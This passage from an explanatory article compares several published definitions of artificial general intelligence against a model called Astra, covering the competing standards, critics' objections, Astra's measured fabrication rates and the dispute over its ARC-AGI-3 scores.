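| Standard | What it requires | Does Astra meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Conversation and expert work in several fields | Yes, if earlier models did |
| OpenAI's charter | Outperforming people at most economically valuable work | No |
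| Hendrycks and colleagues | An educated adult's range across ten abilities | No published profile |
| Marcus and Brundage | Eight of ten demanding tasks | Not shown |
| Fridman's test | Building a billion-dollar company | Not shown |
| Forrester | Learning, collaborating and building tools, in one field and under close supervision | Barely, according to Forrester |

Forrester's standard is the easiest to meet because it requires much less breadth. A system that works well in one field under close supervision may be very useful, but it's hard to see what calling it "general" adds. Forrester also concedes that Astra loses what it learns in a session when the session ends.

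Brockman's claim is hardest to defend by the standard in OpenAI's charter. A model that fails more than half of a set of business workflows doesn't outperform people at most paid work, much of which is physical. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation specialist quoted in Information Age, questions why economic value should define general intelligence at all. Better test results could not settle her objection, which is to the standard itself. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has called AGI an irrelevant marketing term, while also saying that it is "sort of" here.

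Other disagreements are factual. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He seems likely to be right, because Astra did much worse than people on the everyday scenes of Humanity's Sixth Sense, although the people in that comparison were not eight-year-olds. How often Astra invents facts can also be measured. OpenAI's own tests gave a rate of 4.2%, while Artificial Analysis found 51% on a different test, compared with 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both figures for Astra can be right, since a test made of obscure questions will produce far more inventions than ordinary use.

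Nobody disputes Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores, but the argument over them contains both kinds of disagreement. One is about the choice of standard, and concerns whether a model's developer may supply the software that preserves its reasoning. The other is a factual disagreement that a short game isn't enough to test, about whether Astra could use the same memory to learn a job over two weeks, as the hotel receptionist did.
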